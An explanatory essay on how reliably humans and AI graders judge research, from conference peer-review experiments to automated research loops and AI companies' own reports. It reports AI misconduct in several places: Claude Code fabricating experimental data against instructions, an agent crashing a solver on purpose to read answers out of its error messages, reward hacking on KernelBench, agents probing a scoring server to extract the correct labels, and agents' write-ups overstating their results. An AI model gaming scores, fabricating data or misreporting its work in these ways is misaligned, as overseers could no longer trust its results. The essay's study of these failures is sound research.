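AI researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences, where several reviewers score each paper and a more senior researcher recommends accepting or rejecting it. NeurIPS, one of the largest, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, or 26%, according to Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. In 2021 they disagreed about 203 of 882, or 23%, according to Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

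Two committees that accepted the same number of papers at random would have disagreed on 35% of submissions in 2021. That makes Cohen's kappa about 0.35, lower than the figure of about 0.45 for people who compared chatbot answers on MT-Bench. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, compared with the 77% it would have rejected by choosing at random.

Many of these were close calls. Disagreement falls to 16% if decisions that a committee marked as borderline count as matching. But the committees agreed least about the best work. One picked 29 papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, and only three papers were on both lists. The problem isn't unique to NeurIPS. *The Review Lottery* (2026) studies reviews from ICLR, another large conference, and its simulation gives about the same disagreement as NeurIPS found in 2021.

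Reviewers could agree with each other and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by counting their references would agree perfectly. They compared the 2014 scores with the papers' citation counts seven years later. Scores and citations were uncorrelated among accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. However, citations are a rough measure of quality, and the scores of accepted papers probably vary too little for a strong correlation to appear.

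The human baseline is even lower for a grader that compares papers side by side. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences in several disciplines. When one reviewer scored one paper above another, a different reviewer agreed about the order 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An AI grader can therefore match human reviewers at this task without being very good at it.

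### AI reviews of finished papers

By that standard, AI reviewers matched human reviewers by the middle of 2026. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) compares an automated reviewer's accept-or-reject decisions with the agreement between human reviewers in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. On a measure that appears to give equal weight to accepted and rejected papers, the AI reviewer was 69% accurate and people were 66% accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. On papers from after the model's training cutoff, both were 66% accurate, so the model probably hadn't just memorized which papers were accepted.

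Papers by AI agents may be harder to judge, because they can look polished while reporting experiments the agents never ran. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collected 201 research tasks from conference workshops and had agents write complete papers on ten of them. The grader's score for each paper was the average of rubric scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ten experienced reviewers also scored papers, two to each paper. On all five criteria, including novelty and soundness, the gap between the grader's score and a person's was not significantly larger than the gap between two people's scores.

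A grader's scores can be as close to reviewers' scores as the reviewers' scores are to each other, even if the grader can't tell good papers from bad ones. Suppose two reviewers each flip a coin to decide whether a paper gets a 3 or a 7. Their scores differ by 2 points on average. A grader that gives every paper a 5 also differs from each of them by 2 points.

The fabricated results the grader caught are better evidence that it was useful. When an experiment wouldn't run, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, tended to make up data, even when its instructions forbade this. By the grader's count, it did so in eight of ten tasks. Human reviewers caught some of these cases from the papers alone. One noticed that random sampling had scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5. The grader caught more because it also read the code and logs. Access to the source material also made a large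 difference for the graders in Kumar and colleagues' experiments.

PaperBench, an earlier benchmark, involves an easier grading task. Agents try to replicate a published AI paper, and the grader checks their work against a rubric that people wrote. Chen and colleagues report that the grader aligned well with human reviewers. But the rubric lists what a successful replication contains, so grading doesn't require judging whether the research was worth doing.

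### AI reviewers at real conferences

The largest trial so far took place at the AAAI conference, which added one clearly labeled AI review to each of 22,977 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that examined each paper in five stages, ran code to check the mathematics, searched for related work and criticized its own draft. Producing all the reviews took less than a day, and each cost less than a dollar. They contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

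In 5,834 survey responses, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews were rated worse for trivial complaints, technical errors of their own and unhelpful suggestions. The most common criticism in written comments was that the AI reviews were bad at judging a paper's novelty and importance. The survey was voluntary, and authors were more enthusiastic than reviewers.

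An experiment by Biswas and colleagues supports this. They had one model insert 783 flaws into published papers and a second model check whether reviews mentioned them. The full review system caught 64% of the flaws, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It caught 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of the flaws concerning a paper's significance. The stage that examined significance had caught 53%, so the system found some of these flaws but left them out of the final review. The experiment counted only the flaws that reviews caught, so a reviewer that objected to everything would also have scored well.

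AI reviewers have done worse at scoring papers than at commenting on them. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, analyzed the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, of which detection software classed 21% as AI-generated. Among papers with both kinds of review, a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time using human scores and 71% of the time using AI scores. This comparison may favor the human reviewers, because people also made the final decisions and may have given more weight to reviews that seemed human.

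In a separate test on 60 papers, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. With so few papers, the true correlation with human scores could be anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 0.4. The AI reviewers also gave higher scores than people did. GPT-5.1 averaged 7.3 and a Claude model 6.1, while people averaged 4.3.

Baumann and colleagues then gave a model each paper and its AI review and told it to rewrite the paper. The rewrites added no new research, but AI reviewers scored them 0.45 points higher on average. Some papers may have become clearer and deserved a slightly higher score. Still, a developer who trained an AI researcher on these scores would reward changes in wording, and training would optimize for higher scores far more strongly than a single rewrite does.

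*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at another conference, ICML 2026. The trial compared human reviewers who were banned from using language models with reviewers who could use them to understand papers and polish their writing. Neither policy allowed a model to judge a paper, so the trial did not test AI reviewers. Acceptance rates were almost identical, at 27.0% and 26.5%, but 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using a model anyway, which would tend to shrink any difference.

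### Screening ideas before anyone writes code

A grader that could reject bad proposals would speed up research more than one that could only review finished papers, because it could stop flawed experiments before they were run. Suppose a researcher believes that a new training method makes models more honest, and plans to test it by comparing a large model trained with the method to a small one trained without it. The difference in size could explain whatever result they get. A reader can see this problem from the proposal alone.

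Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, tested whether models notice such problems. They took papers submitted to ICLR from 2022 to 2026, removed the results, and reduced each paper to its hypothesis and planned experiments. They used the original reviewers' scores to label each proposal sound or unsound, and dropped papers whose reviewers gave middling scores or disagreed too much. This left 641 sound proposals and 458 unsound ones. The table shows what share of the sound and unsound proposals some of the 12 models accepted, first with a standard prompt and then with a strict one that told them to reject unless the proposal was clearly strong.

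| Grader | Unsound accepted, standard | Sound accepted, standard | Unsound accepted, strict | Sound accepted, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 98.9% | 12.9% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 96.1% | 10.9% | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 12 | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.2% |

With the standard prompt, the average model performs almost exactly like the lenient grader in the earlier filtering example, which barely improved the pool. If 20% of the proposals were sound, screening them with Claude Opus 4.6 and the strict prompt would raise that share to 37%, but also reject a third of the sound ones. GPT-5.4 was the best of the 12 models with the standard prompt, but with the strict one it rejected every proposal. A developer would have to tune the prompt for each model, using proposals whose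 quality people had already judged.

The original reviewers had seen the results, which may have influenced their opinion of the methods. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the same text the models saw, with one researcher per proposal. The models still accepted 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound. They accepted 63% of those that both the researcher and the original reviewers judged unsound, so errors in the labels can't easily explain the models' leniency.

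GPT-5.4 did detect blatant flaws. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, its acceptance rate fell from 77% to 1%. It was much less sensitive to subtler flaws. Graders were still too lenient when they could search the literature. The study covers only models from the spring of 2026 or earlier, not the stronger ones that followed.

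### Predicting which experiment will work

A sound experiment can still waste computing power if the idea fails. *MLR-Bench* and *SoundnessBench* compare graders with human opinion, but a prediction about an experiment can be checked against its results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) proposed a simple test of this kind, in which a model reads two research ideas and predicts which will do better on a set of benchmarks.

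*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) collects 2,653 real experiments on training and running language models. Each experiment changed something, such as the learning rate or the model's design, and measured the effect. The experiments took about 172,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, an average of 65 hours each. Claude Opus 5 read descriptions of experiments whose results it hadn't seen and predicted the gain from each.

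The researchers compared the predicted ranking with the real one using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. Across five research settings, Claude averaged 0.51 without past results and 0.77 with records of earlier experiments in the same setting. In a different set of tests, records from other settings raised the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73.

Claude made better predictions than standard statistical methods that used the same records, and one example suggests why. A method based on similarity predicted that a change to one model's optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model during training, would improve it by 0.018 on the study's measure, because similar changes had usually helped in other settings. But this model already used a good optimizer of that kind, and the change made it worse by 0.036. Claude predicted a drop of 0.035 without seeing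 any records.

Better predictions saved computing power. Suppose a lab has 16 candidate experiments but only enough computing power to run three. An experiment takes about 65 chip-hours on average, so running three takes about 195 and running all 16 takes about 1,040. When Claude picked the three using past records from the same setting, it lost 58% less gain on average from missing the best candidate than it did without the records. In a longer search limited to 24 experiments, the records raised the best improvement found by 16%.

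Having the records mattered more than which model was used. When Wang and colleagues tested 13 models on one set of experiments, the weakest model with records beat the strongest without them. More reasoning raised the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records raised it to 0.89 even with the least reasoning. If this holds generally, better models alone won't make good graders of experiments, because part of the skill has to come from running experiments.

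*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a study of how well models design experiments, included a test of how well they predict results. Models forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments, and Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the typical change between successive scores in the same project. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61. A perfect forecaster would still have an error of at least 0.21, because the same experiment gives different results when repeated. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it around 2030.

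In the main test, models and human experts designed experiments for eight AI research problems, and the same coding agent ran them all. The best human expert on each problem needed 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

Models were worse than the experts at judging what a result meant. If two identical training runs can differ by half a point by chance, an improvement of 0.3 points may also be chance. The strongest human participants measured this variation in their first experiment and ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

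All eight problems had a clear score, which makes them closer to verifiable tasks than most research is. For four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn also tested models with the score hidden, so the models had to judge their own progress. Claude Opus 5 fell from slightly more efficient than the experts to about half as efficient, and the older Opus 4.5's efficiency fell by a similar proportion. The experts could see the score, so the comparison is unfair to the models, and with four problems the drop could be due to chance. But Opus 4.5 often built tests for itself that predicted the real score poorly, as one would expect if grading was part of the difficulty.

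### When agents can't use the criticism

A grader's criticism helps only if the researcher can act on it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) followed agents through whole research projects. In their "shadow evaluation", an agent works on the main question of a paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors grade the result. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months thinking about the question.

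The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, and the other about detecting when a model that works with tables of data receives data unlike what it was built for. For each paper's research question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in credits for its own use, extra credits for experiments, and full access to a virtual machine and the web. It also had feedback from three outside AI reviewing tools and a separate agent that saw only the finished paper and the NeurIPS review form.

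The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but the finished papers were bad. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the tables paper a 1, both clear rejections. The authors objected to poorly chosen data, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence and writing that was hard to understand.

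Across fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It also raised many of the objections the authors later made. David Africa, who co-wrote the persona paper, complained that the traits under study looked hand-picked, the same word the AI reviewer had used. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the other paper, wrote that the agent had tried a few signals, failed, and jumped to the conclusion that no signal could work. The AI reviewer had warned that six failed statistics didn't establish this.

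The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviews listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

The agents had given up on their best ideas by the time the reviews arrived. The persona agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The tables agent tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It then spent the rest of the project arguing that the problem had no solution of the kind it had looked for. Neither agent started over, although both had more than half of their credits left at the end.

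On these two projects, accurate criticism did not lead to good research. A grader that filters an agent's drafts can't help if none of them is good, and a list of flaws doesn't supply a better idea. Human researchers who received the same reviews might have started over.

The experiment is much weaker evidence that the AI reviewer was a good judge overall. Kirgis and colleagues note that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times. The AI reviewer's usual verdict was "weak reject", milder than the experts' verdicts, and a harsher one might have persuaded the agents to change course. Kirgis and colleagues also suggest that a reliable judge of research could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. This would work only if the judge could tell better drafts from worse ones. If all 16 drafts in a group got the same weak reject,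 DeepSeek's training method would score each one zero, and the model would learn nothing.

The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also answered the same questions in their own way, so they might have been hard on a different approach. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. They published the expert reviews so that others can judge. The criticisms are severe enough that a blind reviewer would probably have rejected the papers too.

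A rerun of the tables project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, although that agent did find real data. It spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, and its AI reviewer kept rejecting the drafts. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

Newer models may well do better. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, Opus 4.8 was slightly less efficient than the best human experts at designing experiments, and Opus 5.5 was more than twice as efficient. But those tests reward steady improvement on a known score, while the agents in the shadow evaluations failed because they didn't recognize when to abandon an approach.

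## Automated research loops that keep whatever scores better

Agents do much better at research when a program can score each attempt. They can then try hundreds of changes, most of them useless, and keep the few that raise the score. Grading is nearly solved on such tasks, so progress on them gives some idea of how fast AI research might go if the rest of it had good graders.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is an early system of this kind. It improves a coding agent, which is a language model with tools for reading, editing and running code, by having the agent rewrite its own tools and instructions. The language model itself stays the same. Each round has four steps:

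1. The system picks an agent from an archive, which at first contains only one.
2. That agent makes a change to its own code, such as a better tool for editing files.
3. The changed agent attempts a set of programming tasks, and test programs score the results.
4. The system uses the score to decide whether the new agent joins the archive.

Many of the tasks come from SWE-bench, a collection of problems that users reported in public software projects. Over 80 rounds, the agent went from solving 20% of these problems to 50%.

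Keeping an archive works better than always building on the latest version, because some changes raise scores only later. For example, a new tool for viewing several files at once might lower an agent's score from 30% to 28%, but a later agent that uses the tool well might reach 45%. A system that kept only the best agent would have discarded the tool. However, Kirgis and colleagues note that the loop did not change some parts of its own search process.

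AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, uses a similar loop to search for better programs and algorithms. A language model proposes changes to a program, and an automatic test scores each version. The system has improved on known solutions to problems in mathematics and computing, and has sped up kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips.

### Speeding up a training run

The same method can improve the training of language models. In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, an agent edits the code that trains a small model, runs it, and keeps a change if the result is better. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the loop ran 700 experiments overnight. It found ways to speed up training, but the number of experiments is little evidence of how hard those improvements would have been for people to find.

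The NanoGPT speedrun allows a better comparison because people have worked on it for years. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 86 seconds. One record introduced Muon, an optimizer that companies later used to train much larger models.

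Four of the records credit an AI agent along with a person. METR did not consider any of the four ideas deep, but they were much like other recent contributions. In one case, an agent called Station discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a problem people had missed for months. These successes are hard to interpret because nobody has reported how many attempts failed or how much the human partners contributed.

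In July, METR (2026) therefore ran six models on the speedrun without human help. Each started from the 78th record and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. To estimate what the same progress would cost if people did the work, METR interviewed two leading contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each record. Both methods suggested that a 1% speedup takes very roughly 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

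GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR ran the final programs again. Training times vary from run to run, so a loop that keeps the fastest result may keep the luckiest one. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the training program. If none of 650 variants helped, and each measured time had a typical random error of 0.3%, the best variant would still appear about 0.9% faster. Averaging eight runs of every variant would reduce this false gain to about 0.3%. New runs of the winner would on average show no gain, which is why METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times.

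After these checks, Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, which is what one or two human contributions usually achieve. METR summarizes such results with an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress. The agent is better value only on budgets below the horizon. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, compared with about $250,000 of human work on the speedrun so far.

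These horizons are very uncertain because they depend on the estimated cost of human work. The horizon for Opus 4.8 rises to $14,400 if the human work for a 1% speedup costs $10,000, and falls to $120 if it costs $1,000. The models also started from a program that earlier agents had contributed to, so some of the easiest improvements may already have been made.

Not all of the real gains were useful. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer praised GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data but described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs". Some changes were too closely fitted to the contest's target. For example, GPT-5.5 froze part of the model once its loss came within about 0.001 of the target, which saves time in the contest but would be little use for training another model.

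Newer models have done much better on similar tasks. The forum post *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (SOTA means "state of the art") describes a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible. Claude Fable 5 improved on the best existing program, which took 1.98 seconds, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't.

The AI company Prime Intellect tested agents on another version of the NanoGPT speedrun, which counts training steps instead of seconds. Plushcap's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a summary of the project, describes 153 runs with 18 models. Fable 5 did best, reducing the number of steps from about 3,290 to 2,726. That is 81.7% of the way to 2,600, the lowest number anyone has claimed. The agents knew that a better method existed but had to find improvements themselves, which they did mostly by changing the optimizer.

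On some problems, people may no longer be better value than models at any budget. Jaffe and Sherburn also added up the cost of salaries, chips and running the models on four of their research problems. Claude Opus 5.5 consistently got better results than the human experts for less money, so there was no expenditure horizon to measure within the budgets they observed. However, the experts' results varied widely.

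### Cheating, and scores that agents can't see

A loop that keeps whatever scores better will also keep changes that raise the score by cheating. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent that had to write a solver for a task it couldn't do honestly. The agent wrote a solver that crashed on purpose with error messages containing the correct answers, then read the messages and submitted those answers.

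One defense against cheating is to select agents using scores they never see. The company Weco did this in AIDE², a system that improves an AI research agent. An inner loop runs experiments to raise a score, while an outer loop changes the inner loop's tools and instructions. According to the website Noqta, agents tried to raise their public scores, but the outer loop used private scores to choose which agents to keep. Cheating that raised only the public score therefore didn't help an agent get selected.

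On KernelBench, a set of kernel-writing tasks that the loop hadn't trained on, the rate of reward hacking was 63% for the starting agent, 42% for an agent that people had tuned, and 34% for AIDE85, one of the agents that the loop produced. AIDE² had added several defenses without being told to, including prompts that warned against overfitting and a filter for suspiciously extreme results. It also fixed a bug in its own scoring software that it could have exploited.

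That is a large improvement, but someone still needs to check the results of an agent with a 34% reward hacking rate. Private scores, like any held-out test, also can't reveal a trick that works on every task, such as writing a fast program that fails only on inputs larger than any in the tests.

### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a problem about grading. A weak model labels which of two chat answers people would prefer, and gets many of the labels wrong. The agents have to use these labels to train a stronger model that judges the answers better than the weak model does. People would be in the weak model's position if they had to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

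The researchers, who worked with Anthropic, used a model with half a billion parameters as the teacher and one with 4 billion as the student. They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{a_{\text{student}}-a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}}-a_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{weak}}$ is the teacher's accuracy, $a_{\text{student}}$ the student's, and $a_{\text{ceiling}}$ the accuracy the student would reach if it trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 75% of the time has recovered 75% of the gap.

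In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods that the paper describes as among the most promising from earlier research. Their best result was 23%. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel for five days and reached 97%. They used 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 in computing and model costs, or $22 per agent-hour.

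Each agent worked in its own copy of the software environment, where it could propose methods, write code and train models. The agents shared findings on a forum and could copy each other's code. To test a method, an agent sent its predictions to a server, which held the correct labels and returned only the PGR.

The table shows some of the methods that the agents found.

| Method | Gap recovered |
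|---|---|
| Train first on the labels the weak model is most confident about, then on all of them | 68% |
| Keep the half of the examples whose labels best fit the patterns inside the strong model | 75% |
| Estimate when the weak model tends to be wrong, and correct its labels accordingly | 78% |
| Look for signs of the right answer inside the strong model, then adjust it until its verdicts are confident and don't depend on the order of the answers | 93% |

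The last method uses a known weakness of AI graders: their verdicts can change when the two answers swap places. Conflicting verdicts can't both be right, so the agents could make the student more consistent without knowing any of the correct verdicts.

Some human guidance still helped. When Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different general direction to explore, the group improved faster and finished with a higher score. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, such as having the model train on its own predictions. But in early trials, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they couldn't run a quick, small experiment before committing to a full one.

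The comparison with the two researchers is slightly uneven because they tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The researchers also had less time. If both worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours on the problem, roughly a seventh of the agents' working time. But at METR's rate of $150 an hour, those 112 hours would cost about $17,000 before computing costs, so the agents achieved far more for a similar sum.

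The agents could also request unlimited scores, which made the 97% a less reliable measure of what they had discovered. Some trained models repeatedly with different random starting points, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next. Others worked out the correct labels by changing one answer, resubmitting everything and checking whether the PGR rose. Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when the agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours.

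In the math and coding tests, the agents found shortcuts that ignored the weak model. For math problems, they relied on the most common answer, which was often correct. For coding problems, they ran the programs to see whether they worked. The researchers had not predicted these hacks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them. Wen and colleagues therefore limited the main search to the chat problem, which was harder to cheat on.

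To test whether the agents' discoveries held up beyond the chat problem, the researchers applied two of the methods found there to the math and coding data, adjusting only the settings. The best method worked on both. The second worked on math but failed on code, where the strong model's own first guesses were much less accurate. This is good evidence that the agents found at least one useful general method, since luck on the chat questions wouldn't have helped with math or code.

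Wen and colleagues also used Anthropic's production training system to train a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with the method that had recovered 78% of the gap. The result improved by only half a point, which could have been due to chance. They think the larger model's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels, and that a better way of asking for those preferences might help. They didn't report trying the method that had recovered 97% at that scale, so it's unclear whether it would have worked better.

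People also chose the problem, collected the data and decided what the score would measure. An agent could find a better training method in five days because that measure already existed. Wen and colleagues expect this kind of setup work to become the main bottleneck as agents take over proposing and testing ideas.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, researchers can use a proof checker, which is much harder to fool. It accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, so a persuasive argument with a gap fails.

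A grader that almost never accepts wrong answers makes it practical to search for very rare successes. Suppose only one in a million attempted proofs is right. A grader that passed 0.1% of the wrong ones would approve about 1,000 wrong proofs for every right one. A sound proof checker would approve only the right one, so agents could produce millions of failed proofs and nobody would have to read them.

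In September 2026, Live Science reported that OpenAI had used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem in mathematics about the equations that describe fluid flow. The agents found a solution in 88 hours, and a computer checked the proof. If all of them ran the whole time, they worked for about 880,000 hours, which would take one person working full-time more than 400 years. People could not have reviewed that much mathematics in 88 hours.

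The proof shows that the flow can reach infinite speed when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A checker can confirm this statement, but people have to decide whether it is the one they wanted to prove. The case without an outside force, for example, needs a different proof. The 88 hours may also not include all the work behind the solution. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

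A proof checker can't give AI research the same certainty, because no one can prove from axioms whether a training method that works on a 4-billion-parameter model will work on one a hundred times larger.

### Passing the tests is not enough

Programs that score software are less demanding than proof checkers. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares test results with the judgment of the software's maintainers. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program, and merging it into "main" means adopting it.) Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes by AI agents from 2024 and 2025, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each.

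Maintainers don't always agree with past decisions, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted. They accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a rate of 34% would become a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. They rejected some for poor style and others for breaking another part of the program or not properly fixing the original problem.

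The Darwin Gödel Machine selected agents using tests from the same source, so part of its rise from 20% to 50% probably came from changes that maintainers would have rejected. The agents in METR's study had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their code after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the problems, so METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of better work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better. METR found weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference wasn't statistically significant among models that were the best at release.

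The research organization Epoch AI found a similar problem with agents' accounts of their own research. In its October 2026 test, the best agent achieved only about 35% of the gains of a human-developed method, and the agents' write-ups overstated their success, which would have misled a reviewer who relied on them alone. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no clear score to improve and did even worse.

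### Where the time and money go

Several groups have tested agents on post-training, which turns a model that continues text into a useful assistant. Post-training is a large part of AI companies' work, and benchmarks can measure the result. In one early test, agents had ten hours on a single H100 chip. The best agent's models averaged 23.2% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own versions. But GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a small Google model to score 89% on calling other software correctly, a narrow skill that is easy to measure. Google's own version scored 67%.

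*RSI Arena* (2026) gave ten newer agents up to 1,000 chip-hours each and compared the models they trained with a version that Nvidia trained. GPT-6 Astra's model closed a median of 76% of the gap across 12 benchmarks, while the weakest agent's model closed 32%. More computing didn't reliably help. Gemini 3.8 Flash used only 19 chip-hours, but people preferred its model to those from two agents that used about 1,000. With only ten agents, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from extra computing.

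In *Athanor* (2026), four agents spent about four days training a 4-billion-parameter model to roughly the level of its developer's own version. The work cost about $11,800, and most of the progress came early. The best score reached about 50 after $1,100 and 60 after $2,400. Raising it to 66.1 cost about $8,000 more, even though the agents could measure every improvement.

The agents spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs to finish and 3.6% reasoning about what to do next, so reasoning instantly would have saved them little time. Experiments also made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most of METR's agent runs, although METR thinks its setup was wasteful. Choosing experiments better might therefore save more time than using a faster agent.

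Computing power was less of a constraint for people working on the NanoGPT speedrun. METR interviewed two contributors, one of whom said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Each had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, and both had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

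## What AI companies report from their own work

AI companies now use agents and graders for this kind of work every day. They have data that no outside researcher can collect, but they choose what to publish, and some of what they publish comes from staff estimates or AI graders.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presents several kinds of evidence that Claude is speeding up the company's research. The table shows the basis for each result.

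| Evidence | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making a small model's training code run faster | About 3x in May 2025, 52x in April 2026 | A timer and fixed correctness checks |
| Bugs the automated code reviewer would have caught | About a third | Bugs behind real incidents |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% to 76% in six months | A Claude grader |
| Proposing a better next research step than a person did | 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 64% for Claude Mythos Preview | A Claude grader |
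| Output with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | About 4x | Employees' own estimates |

The training-code test doesn't need a judge. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to reach a 4x speedup on it. The size of the speedup depends heavily on how slow the starting code was, so Anthropic warns against treating it as a speedup of real training.

### The code reviewer

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted. A Claude grader checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before adoption. Anthropic ran the grader on past changes and estimated that it would have stopped about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website.

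These bugs had caused real failures, so it was clear without a grader that they were bugs. They were also hard to spot, since the engineers had missed them, so a grader that catches a third of such bugs is useful.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the reviewer flags sound code, though. Suppose 6 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious bug, and the reviewer catches 2 of them but also flags 5% of the sound changes. Engineers would have to look into about 50 false alarms to find the 2 bugs. Jin and Chen's graders rejected far more than 5% of correct programs, although Anthropic's system may be much better. Comparing the number of incidents per change before and after the company adopted the reviewer would measure its value more directly.

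False alarms matter because human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic. The bottleneck may get worse, since the company expects that once Claude's code is as good as its engineers', they will stop writing code and only review it. Its staff also have far more ideas for projects than they can pursue. An AI reviewer that misses two-thirds of the worst bugs can't take over review from the engineers, but it might let them spend less time on each change.

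### When Claude grades Claude

For the coding tasks, a Claude grader read records of employees' sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It counted a session as a success if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections. In one open-ended task, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude took about two hours to trace the problem to a single debugging setting, work that would normally have taken a person two or three days.

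A lenient grader would make the 76% too high, but leniency alone can't explain the rise. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the true success rates at the start and end, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ the shares that the grader passed. If its pass rates for real successes and failures, $t$ and $f$, stayed the same, then

$$m_2-m_1=(t-f)(p_2-p_1)$$

Since $t-f$ can't exceed 1, a measured rise of 50 points would mean a true rise of at least 50 points.

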